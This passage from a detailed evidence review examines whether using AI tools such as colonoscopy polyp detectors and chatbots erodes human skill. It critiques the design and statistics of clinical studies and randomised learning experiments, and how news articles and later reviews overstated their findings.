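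Other writers misstated what the doctors had become worse at. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) calls the Polish paper a "landmark study" and describes the result as a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy. The fall was six percentage points, not 6%, and the ADR does not measure diagnostic accuracy, since it also depends on the patients. Van Zyl then considers what would happen if psychologists lost diagnostic skill in a similar way. The question is reasonable, but searching a bowel for small growths is very different from interviewing a patient.

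News coverage turned a finding about precancerous growths into one about cancer. Bloomberg Law's *AI Eroded Doctors’ Ability to Spot Cancer Within Months in Study* (2025) mentions precancerous growths in the text, but its headline refers to cancer, and the study included too few cancers to support that. Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* has a more careful headline, with "may", and explains what adenomas are. "Tumor" is technically correct, since adenomas are benign tumours, but many readers will take it to mean cancer.

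Reporters had early access to criticism of the study. Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) is timestamped 00:30 on 13 August in Spain, the same minute as the Bloomberg article. It includes Venet Osmani's objections about workload and the short time span. Allan Tucker calls the paper solid work but adds that it is "only one study" and that the endoscopy departments had major changes partway through.

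Some coverage was still omitting these points ten months later. In June 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* presented the Polish study as showing "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". The article quotes Mori saying more studies are needed to confirm the phenomenon, but it does not explain why the study's design leaves room for doubt. It also does not mention the Japanese study or the Norwegian trial, which Mori co-authored and which had appeared two weeks earlier.

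Caveats can disappear from specialist papers too. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, a review, describes "multicenter evidence" that routine AI use can reduce vigilance. The Polish researchers suggested reduced vigilance as a possible explanation but did not measure it. The review also repeats their argument that the change in patients should have raised detection, without mentioning the drop in age.

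A retelling can be short and still accurate. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on patients with a positive stool test, covers the result in two sentences. It says that an observational study raised concerns about deskilling, and it advises caution in interpreting that study.

### One study, many citations

Each retelling adds a citation, and the citations can start to look like independent evidence. In their editorial *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) write that adenoma detection has declined when endoscopists returned to unaided practice, but they cite the review by Heudel and colleagues instead of the Polish paper. They also write that Heudel and colleagues "documented performance decrements", although the review summarised other people's research. A reader who sees the review and the editorial could easily count two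 sources for the decline, or three after finding the Polish paper, even though all of them depend on the same examinations.

Heudel and colleagues call the evidence of clinical deskilling scarce but "consistent across specialties". However, of the studies in their abstract, only the Polish one compared doctors' unaided performance before and after they had used AI. Two others showed automation bias, because participants made the errors while using AI. In one, wrong AI prompts led 27 breast radiologists to recall more healthy women for further tests. In the other, more than 30% of participants abandoned a correct pathology diagnosis after seeing a wrong AI suggestion under time pressure. The review also describes British laboratories that lost 80–85% of their cervical samples when the country switched to testing for a virus first. This gave staff fewer opportunities to practise, but the cause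 was a change in the screening test, not AI.

Once several reviews have covered the same small body of evidence, later writers can describe it as an established field. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, describes deskilling as "systematically examined in the recent literature". It also lists three mechanisms as already identified, including automation bias. Many papers discuss these mechanisms, but few have tested whether they cause experts to lose skill.

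Suppose a study's result is four times as likely if AI causes deskilling as if it does not. A reader who learns of that result should multiply their odds in favour of deskilling by four. Three independent studies of the same strength should raise the odds by a factor of 64 (4 × 4 × 4), but three reviews that cite the same study should still raise them only by a factor of four. These reviews, editorials and news articles on the fall in unaided detection all depend on the same 1,443 colonoscopies.

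## Stronger clinical designs: parallel rooms, withdrawal and rereading the same scans

Three studies of other doctors and patients add to the evidence from those 1,443 colonoscopies, and each avoids at least one weakness of a three-month before-and-after comparison. The two colonoscopy studies found no decline in experienced doctors' unaided detection. The study of chest scans found a large decline that reversed within months. None of the three followed experts who did not use AI at any point in the study, so they can't show directly what would have happened without it.

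### Three years of parallel rooms

The longest follow-up comes from Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital in Japan. From January 2021 to December 2023, half of its endoscopy rooms had CADe, and the hospital divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues compared 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 examined without it, matching the groups on age, sex, reason for the examination and quality of bowel preparation. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

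Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) presented their results at a conference before the full paper appeared, in *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*. They reported an ADR of 40.5% with CADe and 32.4% without. The paper concludes that detection without CADe did not decline over the three years.

The study covers every season three times, so a bad winter or a brief disruption matters much less than it did in Poland. It is also large enough that a six-point decline in ADR between the earlier and later halves of the unaided examinations would probably have been visible. The margin of error for that difference would be just under four points.

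The parallel rooms are a weaker control than they seem, though, because the same endoscopists worked with and without CADe throughout the study, as the Japanese team explains in *Reply to Henry and East*. Comparing the rooms therefore measures how much CADe helps during an examination. To find out whether the doctors' own skill changed, we again have to compare their unaided detection after exposure with their own earlier results. Matching doesn't solve this problem, because it made patients alike across the two kinds of room but not between 2021 and 2023.

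Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve or get worse for reasons unrelated to AI, so a steady rate could hide a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study the "first robust evidence" that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists. The study included no doctors who had not been exposed to CADe, so that claim is too strong.

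### What a learning curve can hide

The finding also depends on an unusual statistic called CUSUM (cumulative summation), which is a running score. If the standard is an ADR of 25%, each examination without an adenoma adds 0.25 to the score and each examination with one subtracts 0.75. A doctor with an ADR of exactly 25% stays around zero, while a doctor at 35% drops by about 10 points per 100 examinations.

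Okumura and colleagues divided the doctors into high detectors, whose ADR had been at least 25% before CADe arrived, and low detectors, whose ADR had been lower. In unaided examinations, the high detectors had what the researchers call accelerated learning curves, while the low detectors showed no significant change. Misawa and colleagues explain that the high detectors' scores fell below the line for acceptable performance, which they interpret as enhanced skill.

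But a falling score shows that doctors are above the standard, not that they are improving. If the standard was close to 25%, the scores of high detectors who never changed would also have fallen below the line, and so could the scores of some who got worse. For example, if a doctor's ADR declined from 35% to 29%, the score would keep falling, but more slowly, at 4 points per 100 examinations. The paper's more modest wording, that high detectors "maintained a higher ADR", fits this evidence better than the claim that they improved.

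The result for low detectors is also ambiguous because the researchers classified these doctors by a low earlier score, so regression to the mean should have raised their later scores slightly. An unchanged score could therefore hide a small loss. The average doctor also contributed only about 44 unaided examinations, while the researchers tested the score in blocks of 50, so for most doctors the curves are informative only about their group.

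The scores include only examinations from the study period, when CADe was already in use. As in the Taiwanese trial, the scores would not show a drop in the first few weeks of use. The Polish study measured those early months, so the two results can both be right.

There was also a dispute about whether the patients in the two kinds of room were alike. In the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East noticed that doctors found more large adenomas and more cancers in the rooms without CADe. They suggest that CADe may distract doctors with trivial growths. That would be a serious problem while CADe is in use, but it is separate from deskilling.

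The reply attributes the difference to small numbers and to differences between patients that the matching missed. Its percentages for high-grade adenomas, those closest to becoming cancer, don't match its counts. It gives rates of 4.6% without CADe and 3.0% with it, but the counts of 79 and 72 come to 3.4% and 3.1%, a difference well within chance. The difference in cancers is clearer, with 31 in the rooms without CADe and 16 in the rooms with it. By a simple calculation, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

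Those cancers averaged about 2 cm across, a size doctors rarely overlook, so the more likely explanation is that somewhat sicker patients ended up in the rooms without CADe. If those patients also had more adenomas, the unaided ADR of 32.4% overstates the doctors' skill. But a constant difference between the rooms would not hide a decline over time. That would require the patients in the rooms without CADe to become sicker as the study went on.

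### Taking the AI away

In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues removed CADe completely before measuring unaided performance again. Their 13 endoscopists worked at a university hospital, a local hospital and a busy outpatient practice, and performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was PDR-5.

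| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The experienced doctors are the relevant comparison for the Polish group. Their detection rate hardly changed, and the researchers report that they observed no deskilling. But the confidence interval is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, as well as with a rise of about two. Before CADe, the odds of finding a polyp were 304 to 771, or 0.394. Multiplying by the lower end of the interval, 0.76, gives odds of 0.300, or a detection rate of 0.300 / 1.300 = 23.1%.

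The corresponding odds ratio in Poland was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89 that overlaps the Norwegian one. If both studies were measuring the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large between their results about 7% of the time. A true fall of three or four points would fit both intervals. The results would also fit no effect in Norway and a decline in Poland that had little to do with AI. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* nevertheless describes research on deskilling as inconsistent because one study found a decline and the other did not.

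The small number of doctors limits the Norwegian trial as much as it limits the Polish study. Treating each of the six experienced doctors as one observation gives an average rise of half a point, with an interval from a fall of seven points to a rise of eight. An equally cautious test left the Polish fall statistically inconclusive, so anyone who dismisses the Polish result on that basis should also consider the Norwegian result too imprecise to settle the question.

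Too little exposure probably does not explain the Norwegian result, since each experienced doctor performed about 181 examinations with CADe, compared with about 39 per doctor in the Polish study's second period. How much they relied on it is less clear. Their detection was no better with CADe than before, and the researchers suggest that experienced doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the tool and used it less effectively. Some endoscopists found its alert sound disturbing. We expect little deskilling in a doctor who mostly ignores CADe, because that doctor keeps practising the search.

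PDR-5 could also miss the kind of loss that CADe is most likely to cause, because it excludes the small growths that CADe mainly helps doctors find. The Polish ADR included adenomas of any size. If working with CADe made doctors worse only at spotting the smallest growths, the ADR would fall but PDR-5 might not change. Such a loss would still be deskilling, though it would matter less to patients.

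### Who performed the examinations

The odds ratio of 1.03 indicates that the inexperienced doctors were almost no better at finding polyps after giving up CADe than before using it. The share of patients in whom they found polyps did rise, from 31.9% to 36.3%, but most of that rise came from a change in how many of the examinations each doctor performed.

Three of the seven did very few examinations after CADe was gone, and they had the lowest detection rates to begin with. These figures, calculated from the published counts, separate them from their colleagues:

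| Inexperienced endoscopists | Before CADe | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Three who did few examinations at the end | 24.7% (74 of 299) | 17.9% (10 of 56) |
| The other four | 37.5% (142 of 379) | 38.8% (163 of 420) |
| All seven | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |

Neither group of doctors improved by anything close to 4.4 points. The overall rate rose mainly because the three low detectors' share of the examinations fell from 44% to 12%. If each doctor had kept their detection rate from before CADe but performed the number of examinations they did at the end, the overall rate would have been 35.8%. The change in who performed the examinations therefore explains all but about half a point of the rise.

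Like the Polish researchers, Pedersen and colleagues dealt with this by using a statistical model that accounted for lasting differences between doctors. Any study that pools results from several doctors needs to do this, because a clinic's ADR can rise or fall when the doctor with the highest ADR works more or goes on leave. In a small study, changes in one or two doctors' schedules can look like a loss or gain of skill.

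But the odds ratios for the period after removal do not account for changes in the patients. The researchers adjusted for patient differences only when a factor had a p-value below 0.1 on its own, and the comparison of the first and last phases did not meet that threshold. So the adjustment they report covers the inexperienced doctors' gain while using CADe, but not the finding of no deskilling.

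The change in patients probably makes little difference for the experienced doctors. The share of their patients who came for surveillance fell from 11.4% to 8.0%, and changes in the reasons for referral should have lowered detection by about half a point, around half of the small fall they had. The inexperienced doctors' patients changed in the opposite direction. The share with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors seldom find polyps, fell from 25.8% to 15.1%, and the median age rose from 56 to 61. The new mix of referrals alone should have raised detection by nearly three points. Some of that expected rise overlaps with the change in doctors, because a doctor who sees many patients with bowel disease will have a low detection rate. But the inexperienced doctors could still have had a small loss that the odds ratio of 1.03 does not show.

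They also had time to learn, since their examinations after removal took place on average 17 months later than those before CADe. Trainees' detection may level off early, and the researchers cite a Norwegian study in which it did not change after the first 300 colonoscopies. But if these doctors would have kept improving without CADe, their lack of improvement over those 17 months would be a harm from using it. As in Japan, there was no comparison group of similar doctors working without CADe, so we can't tell whether they would have improved.

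### Whether the effect fades

Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the Polish effect might fade once doctors stop using CADe, and a brief effect could easily have gone undetected in the Norwegian trial. Each experienced doctor did about 174 examinations in the phase after losing CADe. If each doctor's polyp detection rate was six points lower for the first 40 and then recovered, the average for the whole phase would be only 1.4 points lower, which the trial could not distinguish from no change.

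But we would expect the same result if CADe had no effect on skill. The suggestion depends on AI having caused the Polish fall, which the Norwegian data do not help to establish. The researchers found no significant effect of time on detection, but they counted time in three-month intervals from each doctor's first examination in the study. A more useful check would compare each doctor's first few weeks without CADe with their later weeks without it. The researchers could do this with their existing records, although there would be few examinations from those first weeks.

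A study of chest scans provides better evidence for a temporary effect because it measured unaided performance twice after AI use. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used 980 computed tomography (CT) scans, which show detailed cross-sections of the body. Three senior radiologists had read these scans for pulmonary nodules before their department used AI. Pulmonary nodules are small spots in the lung that are usually harmless but can be early cancers.

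The radiologists then spent about 26 months using AI to look for nodules. After they stopped, each of them reread their own old scans without AI, then reread them again after three months of working without it. They reported at least one nodule in 37.8% of the scans originally, 26.5% in the first rereading and 43.2% in the second. Compared with the original reading, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67) for the first rereading and 1.25 (1.12 to 1.40) for the second. Most of the difference came from nodules of 5 mm or less.

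That initial fall of 11 points is nearly twice as large as the Polish one. It also followed a much longer exposure to AI, and small nodules are what a less thorough search would miss. If the result is reliable, radiologists who suddenly lose their AI perform worst just afterwards and recover within a few months. Wu and colleagues describe this as a possible "vulnerability window" during system failures or changes in how a department works.

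### What identical scans fix

Rereading the same scans avoids the main objection to the Polish study, because neither the season nor a change in referrals could alter what was in the images. Each scan also went back to the radiologist who had signed the original report, so the mix of radiologists could not change either.

The reading conditions did change. The original reports were part of patients' care. A radiologist writing one may know that the patient smokes or has had cancer, and will be responsible if the report omits something important. In the rereadings, the radiologists had only the images, and no patient was waiting for the result, so they might have looked less carefully or bothered less with tiny nodules. Some of the 11-point fall could therefore be due to the move from clinical work to a research exercise.

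The two rereadings took place under the same conditions, so comparing them avoids this problem. The rate rose by 16.7 points from the first to the second. But the radiologists had seen all the scans only about three months earlier, so memory may have affected the result. Nobody could remember 980 scans in detail, but the radiologists might have recognized some striking ones. They may also have become more used to the exercise, or guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

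If the radiologists had simply recovered from the effects of AI, we would expect their rate in the second rereading to return to about 37.8%. It was 5.4 points higher. Unless they had ended up better than they were before AI, something other than recovery must have made them report more nodules. That other factor might account for more than 5.4 points of the rise, but we can't tell how much more from the three rates.

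Reporting more nodules also may not mean reading more accurately. Wu and colleagues had no independent record of which scans contained nodules, and they say their results concern reporting rather than accuracy. A radiologist judges both whether a faint spot looks like a nodule and whether it is definite or important enough to report. Seeing an AI mark many tiny spots for two years could make someone less willing to report them without making them worse at seeing them.

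In the first rereading, the radiologists reported a nodule in 110 fewer scans than originally. They may have missed or dismissed real nodules, or the original reports may have mistaken blood vessels for nodules, in which case the rereadings were more accurate. A panel of other specialists could examine the disputed scans and judge which reading was more accurate. Without that check, the study shows that the radiologists changed how often they reported nodules, but not that they became worse at finding them.

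Finally, only three people read the 980 scans. If one of them had read a third of the scans and halved their reporting rate, the overall rate would have fallen by about six points even if the other two had not changed. The most helpful addition would have been a comparison group of radiologists who had never used AI, rereading their own old scans on the same schedule. Any fall in their reporting rate would have shown the effect of the research setting.

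The recovery could have followed a loss of either skill or effort. The radiologists spent those three months reading scans without AI, which gave them practice as well as time to drop old habits, and people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The study is evidence against a permanent loss of skill after about two years with AI, if the second rereading was at least as accurate as the original reports.

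The radiologists' apparently slow recovery also makes the Norwegian result a little harder to explain as a fading effect. In the experienced group, the average examination after removal came only about four months after the average one with CADe. If endoscopists recovered as slowly, some of the loss should still have been present. But the interval around the Norwegian estimate is wide enough to include such a loss, and most of the change in the CT study involved small growths, which PDR-5 would not count.

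### Doctors who trained with AI

A study from Kraków is relevant to never-skilling. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who had trained with CADe and three who had trained without it. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined each endoscopist's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after qualifying.

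When working without CADe, those who had trained with it had an ADR of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easily missed, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%. Orzeszko and colleagues think that CADe's many false alarms may have taught the trainees to inspect the bowel lining more closely. Their inspections took about a minute longer, although 38% of the inspection times were missing.

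Comparing doctors at the same career stage avoids the problem of learning over time that affects the Japanese and Norwegian studies. The two groups of patients were also similar in age, sex and reason for referral. But the researchers did not randomly assign trainees to learn with or without CADe, and they had no detection rates from the training period. Several mentors supervised the trainees, and the paper cites evidence that trainees detect more adenomas when their mentor has a high ADR.

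The reported interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, does not account for there being only three doctors in each group. Detection rates vary widely among new endoscopists, and the paper cites a range of 14% to 36% for trainees. If their true rates had a standard deviation of five points, the average rates of two groups of three would differ by at least five points about one time in five, even if CADe had no effect on training.

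The new endoscopists may also have kept using CADe after training, since the researchers excluded any later examinations done with it and would not have needed to if there were none. If so, the study measured the unassisted performance of doctors who still used AI in other examinations, as the Polish study did. The result gives reason to doubt that learning with CADe necessarily harms trainees, but it is weak evidence that CADe helps them. It also has little bearing on experts, who already have a way of searching that CADe could disrupt.

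In their reply, the Japanese team mentions this study, the Polish one and a third, *Impact of introducing artificial intelligence on colonoscopy* (2025) by Takasu, Kogure and colleagues. The third study was also retrospective, so changes in the patients or the choice of records could have affected its results. The team concludes that studies of deskilling with CADe differ too much in length, participants and methods to support a definite answer.

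Larger studies will not necessarily show whether doctors' unaided detection has changed. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes research on computer-aided detection (CADe) across the US health system for military veterans. About three-quarters of the 124 endoscopists surveyed said they used CADe in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies. The remaining unaided examinations could have been informative. But the researchers had no record of whether a doctor had used CADe in any given examination, so they could not tell which ones were unaided.

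### The clinical studies compared

| Study | Participants and design | Performance without AI | Problems the design reduces | Main remaining problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced endoscopists, three months before and after CADe arrived | ADR fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Changes of staff | Different patients, suspension of screening, no unexposed doctors |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53 endoscopists, CADe in half the rooms for three years | No decline reported; ADR 32.4% overall | Seasons and brief disruptions | Learning over time, a possible early drop, no unexposed doctors |
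| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced group | Six endoscopists before, during and after CADe | PDR-5 28.3% before, 27.2% after | Operator mix, continuing use of AI | A fall of five points still possible, smallest polyps not counted |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced group | Seven endoscopists before, during and after CADe | PDR-5 31.9% before, 36.3% after; odds ratio 1.03 | Operator mix, continuing use of AI | Learning over time, different patients, few examinations by three doctors |
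| Wu and colleagues | Three radiologists rereading 980 of their own scans | Nodules reported in 37.8%, then 26.5%, then 43.2% | All differences between patients | Research setting, memory, no check of accuracy |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | Three endoscopists trained with CADe, three without | ADR 35.5% against 30.3% | Differences in career stage | Different mentors, only three doctors per group |

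## What randomised experiments show about performance after AI is removed

None of the clinical studies of experts had a group that worked without AI throughout. Randomised experiments do, but their participants are mostly school students, online volunteers and trainees. In these experiments, one group practises a task with AI and another without it, and then both do similar problems without AI.

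The AI group can score lower at the end without anyone having lost a skill, because both groups may have improved, the AI group by less. For learners this is a step towards never-skilling, but it is little evidence of whether an expert would get worse.

### Experiments in which AI users later did worse

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, a second with a version that acted as a tutor, and a third, the control group, with ordinary materials such as the textbook. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the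 first group solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% lower on a later test without the chatbot.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. The AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solution to each problem, so participants could get the answer by typing one word. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used the same design with reading-comprehension questions. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

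AI users did worse than the control groups on the final problems in all three experiments. They solved 57% against the control group's 74% in the first experiment, 71% against 77% in the second, and 76% against 89% in the third. As effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores), these gaps are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42. The second experiment is the most informative about fractions, because it was the largest and tested everyone before the AI group got its assistant. The confidence interval for its gap runs from about 1 to about 12 percentage points.

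Participants could also skip problems, and a skipped problem counted as wrong. AI users skipped more often in the first and third experiments. In the second, they skipped 10% of the final problems and the control group skipped 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If both groups had skipped equally often, the six-point gap would have been roughly half as large. Liu and colleagues reasonably treat skipping as a loss of persistence, but they had told participants that their pay did not depend on correct answers, and people with nothing at stake may give up sooner than a doctor treating a patient.

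In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers, most of them freelance or professional developers. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

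The effect size was 0.74, but with 26 people in each group, a standard calculation gives an interval from about 0.2 to 1.3. The often-quoted figure of 17% is a share of the control group's score in the Turkish trial, but is meant as percentage points in the study of programmers. The paper reports the programmers' difference as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points.

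The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned to do this by running into more errors and fixing them alone. They expect a bigger loss with coding agents, which need less input from the programmer than the chat assistant in their experiment. But the quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it could not support the claim in the headline of The Next Web's *Never-skilling* that programmers who use AI "never learn to debug".

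A few trials had a longer delay before testing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one by Barcaui in which 120 students studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower, which is some evidence of lasting harm to learning.

### Experiments in which AI did no harm or helped

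The second chatbot in the Turkish school, which teachers helped design, gave hints instead of answers. Students who practised with it solved 127% more practice problems than the control group and then scored about the same on the test. Fan points out that finding no detectable deficit suggests, but does not establish, that this design prevents the harm.

In a supervised trial with 211 participants by Contractor and Reyes, which Fan also describes, access to an ordinary AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later.

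The experiments most like medical image reading come from a large teaching hospital in China. He, Li and colleagues (2025, *Tool and tutor?*) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Their AI outlined possible nodules, listed measurements such as size and location, and estimated the probability of cancer. With a 50% cut-off for diagnosing cancer, it was right in 85% of the test cases.

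In the first experiment, 336 novices had the AI during training, during the test, during both or not at all. Novices with no AI at either stage diagnosed 67.8% of the cases correctly, and those who had it only in training diagnosed 71.0% correctly. The gain of 3.2 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3) amounts to about one extra correct diagnosis in 30 cases.

The AI-trained novices' higher overall accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Working alone, they recognised 74.7% of the cancers, compared with 78.8% for novices trained without AI. This difference could be due to chance, but the higher overall accuracy still does not show that training with AI makes people less likely to miss a cancer.

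The second experiment tested whether people also learn from using the AI on actual cases. Novices had its help with the first 15 cases and did the next 15 alone. The earlier help raised their unaided accuracy by 9.9 points, more than AI in training did. He and colleagues suggest that the AI worked like labelled examples, showing novices which features of a scan go with cancer. The novices still had to make the diagnosis, whereas the chatbots in the fraction experiments could give the answer.

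A much smaller trial, described in the review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, points the same way. Twelve radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. Each group had about four people, too few to show that the software teaches as well as an expert.

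It is also possible to change how people use an assistant without restricting what it will do. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 adults practised fractions with an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers only on request. Between problems, some participants saw messages about how much help they had asked for and what this might mean for their learning, which the researchers call metacognitive feedback. Others could earn ten points for a correct answer if they had used no help or only general guidance, but only one point if they had asked for the complete answer.

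The feedback roughly halved the odds that participants would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47). It also raised the odds of a correct answer on the later unaided test (odds ratio 1.51), which would raise a score of 70% to about 78%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. Maier and colleagues note that the students in the Turkish trial had not recognised the harm to their performance, which may be why information helped here when an incentive did not. Everyone in these comparisons had AI, so the odds ratios don't show whether AI users with feedback did as well as people who practised without AI.

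This table lists the comparisons that the experiments' conclusions are based on. It omits the first experiment by Liu and colleagues because of how they excluded participants.

| Experiment | Participants | Practice | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Nearly 1,000 school students across three groups | Four 90-minute sessions | 17% below the control group |
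| Bastani and colleagues, tutor version | The same trial | Four 90-minute sessions | No detectable difference from the control group |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults, fractions | Part of a 15-minute session | 71% correct, against 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 168 adults, reading | Part of a 13-minute session | 76% correct, against 89% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, new library | Up to 35 minutes | About 50% on the quiz, against 67% |
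| He and colleagues, first experiment | 168 medical novices in the two groups compared | One training phase | 71.0% correct, against 67.8% |
| He and colleagues, second experiment | Medical novices | 15 cases | 9.9 points higher |
| Maier and colleagues | 704 adults, fractions | One practice session | Odds of a correct answer 1.51 times as high with feedback as without |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because AI that supplied finished answers mostly lowered later scores, while AI that gave hints, marked features or prompted reflection mostly did not. Fan reads the literature similarly but warns that it is unproven that the difference comes from how much participants think. Researchers have randomised what the AI offers, but they cannot randomise how much a participant then thinks.

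### Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start. Researchers lose that advantage if they regroup participants by how participants used the AI. For instance, weaker problem-solvers may ask for more help, and they would score lower afterwards even if the help had no effect on them.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the chest scan study) analysed data from 124 adults who solved logic puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. Participants first did a round alone. In the next round, which lasted 20 minutes, two groups could ask AI to reveal an object's position, losing 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other. A third group had no AI. Everyone then did a final round alone.

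According to the paper's abstract, participants who requested AI did worse after it was removed. In the final round they placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who made no requests. But the second figure combines the 42 people who had no AI with 33 who could have asked for help but didn't. Those 33 may have been more confident or better at puzzles from the start.

The comparison between the randomised groups is less certain. All three groups improved between the first and last rounds, by 1.95 objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The gap of 0.63 between no AI and cheap help has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 1.6, calculated from the published test. The researchers report this as a difference, with a one-sided p-value below 0.10, but a two-sided test gives about 0.20. In the final round, the groups were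 equally accurate. The cheap-help group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without AI, while the expensive-help group was slightly faster.

The puzzle results therefore don't show that access to AI reduced learning, though they don't rule out a sizeable reduction. Wu, Belem and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time reasoning on their own improved more, but they describe this as only an association, since people who enjoy puzzles might both think for longer and learn faster.

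Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows why comparing people by how they chose to use AI can mislead. Members of the AI group who used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who reported not using it solved 89%. These gaps don't establish that asking for answers harmed performance. The non-users had practised without AI, much like the control group, but the control group solved only 77%. Differences between the people in the two groups must explain most of that 12-point gap. The pretest had not revealed such differences, but its three easy questions were a crude measure of ability.

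The same caution applies to the programmers. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns of use. Seven people who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, and four who had the AI write everything averaged 39%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) correctly calls the average effect of AI access causal and the contrast between patterns descriptive. To test whether the pattern matters, researchers have to randomise something that changes it, as Maier and colleagues did with their feedback.

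### Unequal dropout

Randomised groups also stop being comparable if different kinds of people leave or are excluded from each one. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. The practice rule was meant to remove people who could not do fractions, but people in the AI group could pass it by copying answers, so the researchers excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group (26%) and only 6 of 191 from the AI group (3%).

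If the AI group contained the same share of people who could not pass alone as the control group did, about 50 of its members should have left the sample. About 44 of them would instead have remained among the 185 whose results the researchers analysed. If those 44 solved 10% of the final problems, the other 141 must have solved about 72%. That is almost the same as the control group's 74%, so nearly all of the reported 17-point gap disappears. If the 44 solved 30%, a gap of about nine points remains.

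Liu and colleagues acknowledged this flaw and fixed it in the second experiment by excluding people based on a pretest that everyone took without AI. The exclusion rates were similar, at 11.7% in the AI group and 12.9% in the control group, and the effect size fell from 0.45 to 0.20. The third experiment excluded slightly more people from the AI group than from the control group, but its result held when the researchers also removed the two lowest scorers in the AI group.

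Another problem is that control participants may secretly use AI, so the groups no longer differ as planned. In the first of four pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked their online participants not to use other tools, so some of the control group may have cheated. This could have biased the result in either direction, depending on whether they cheated during practice or on the final problems.

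### No trial with practising experts

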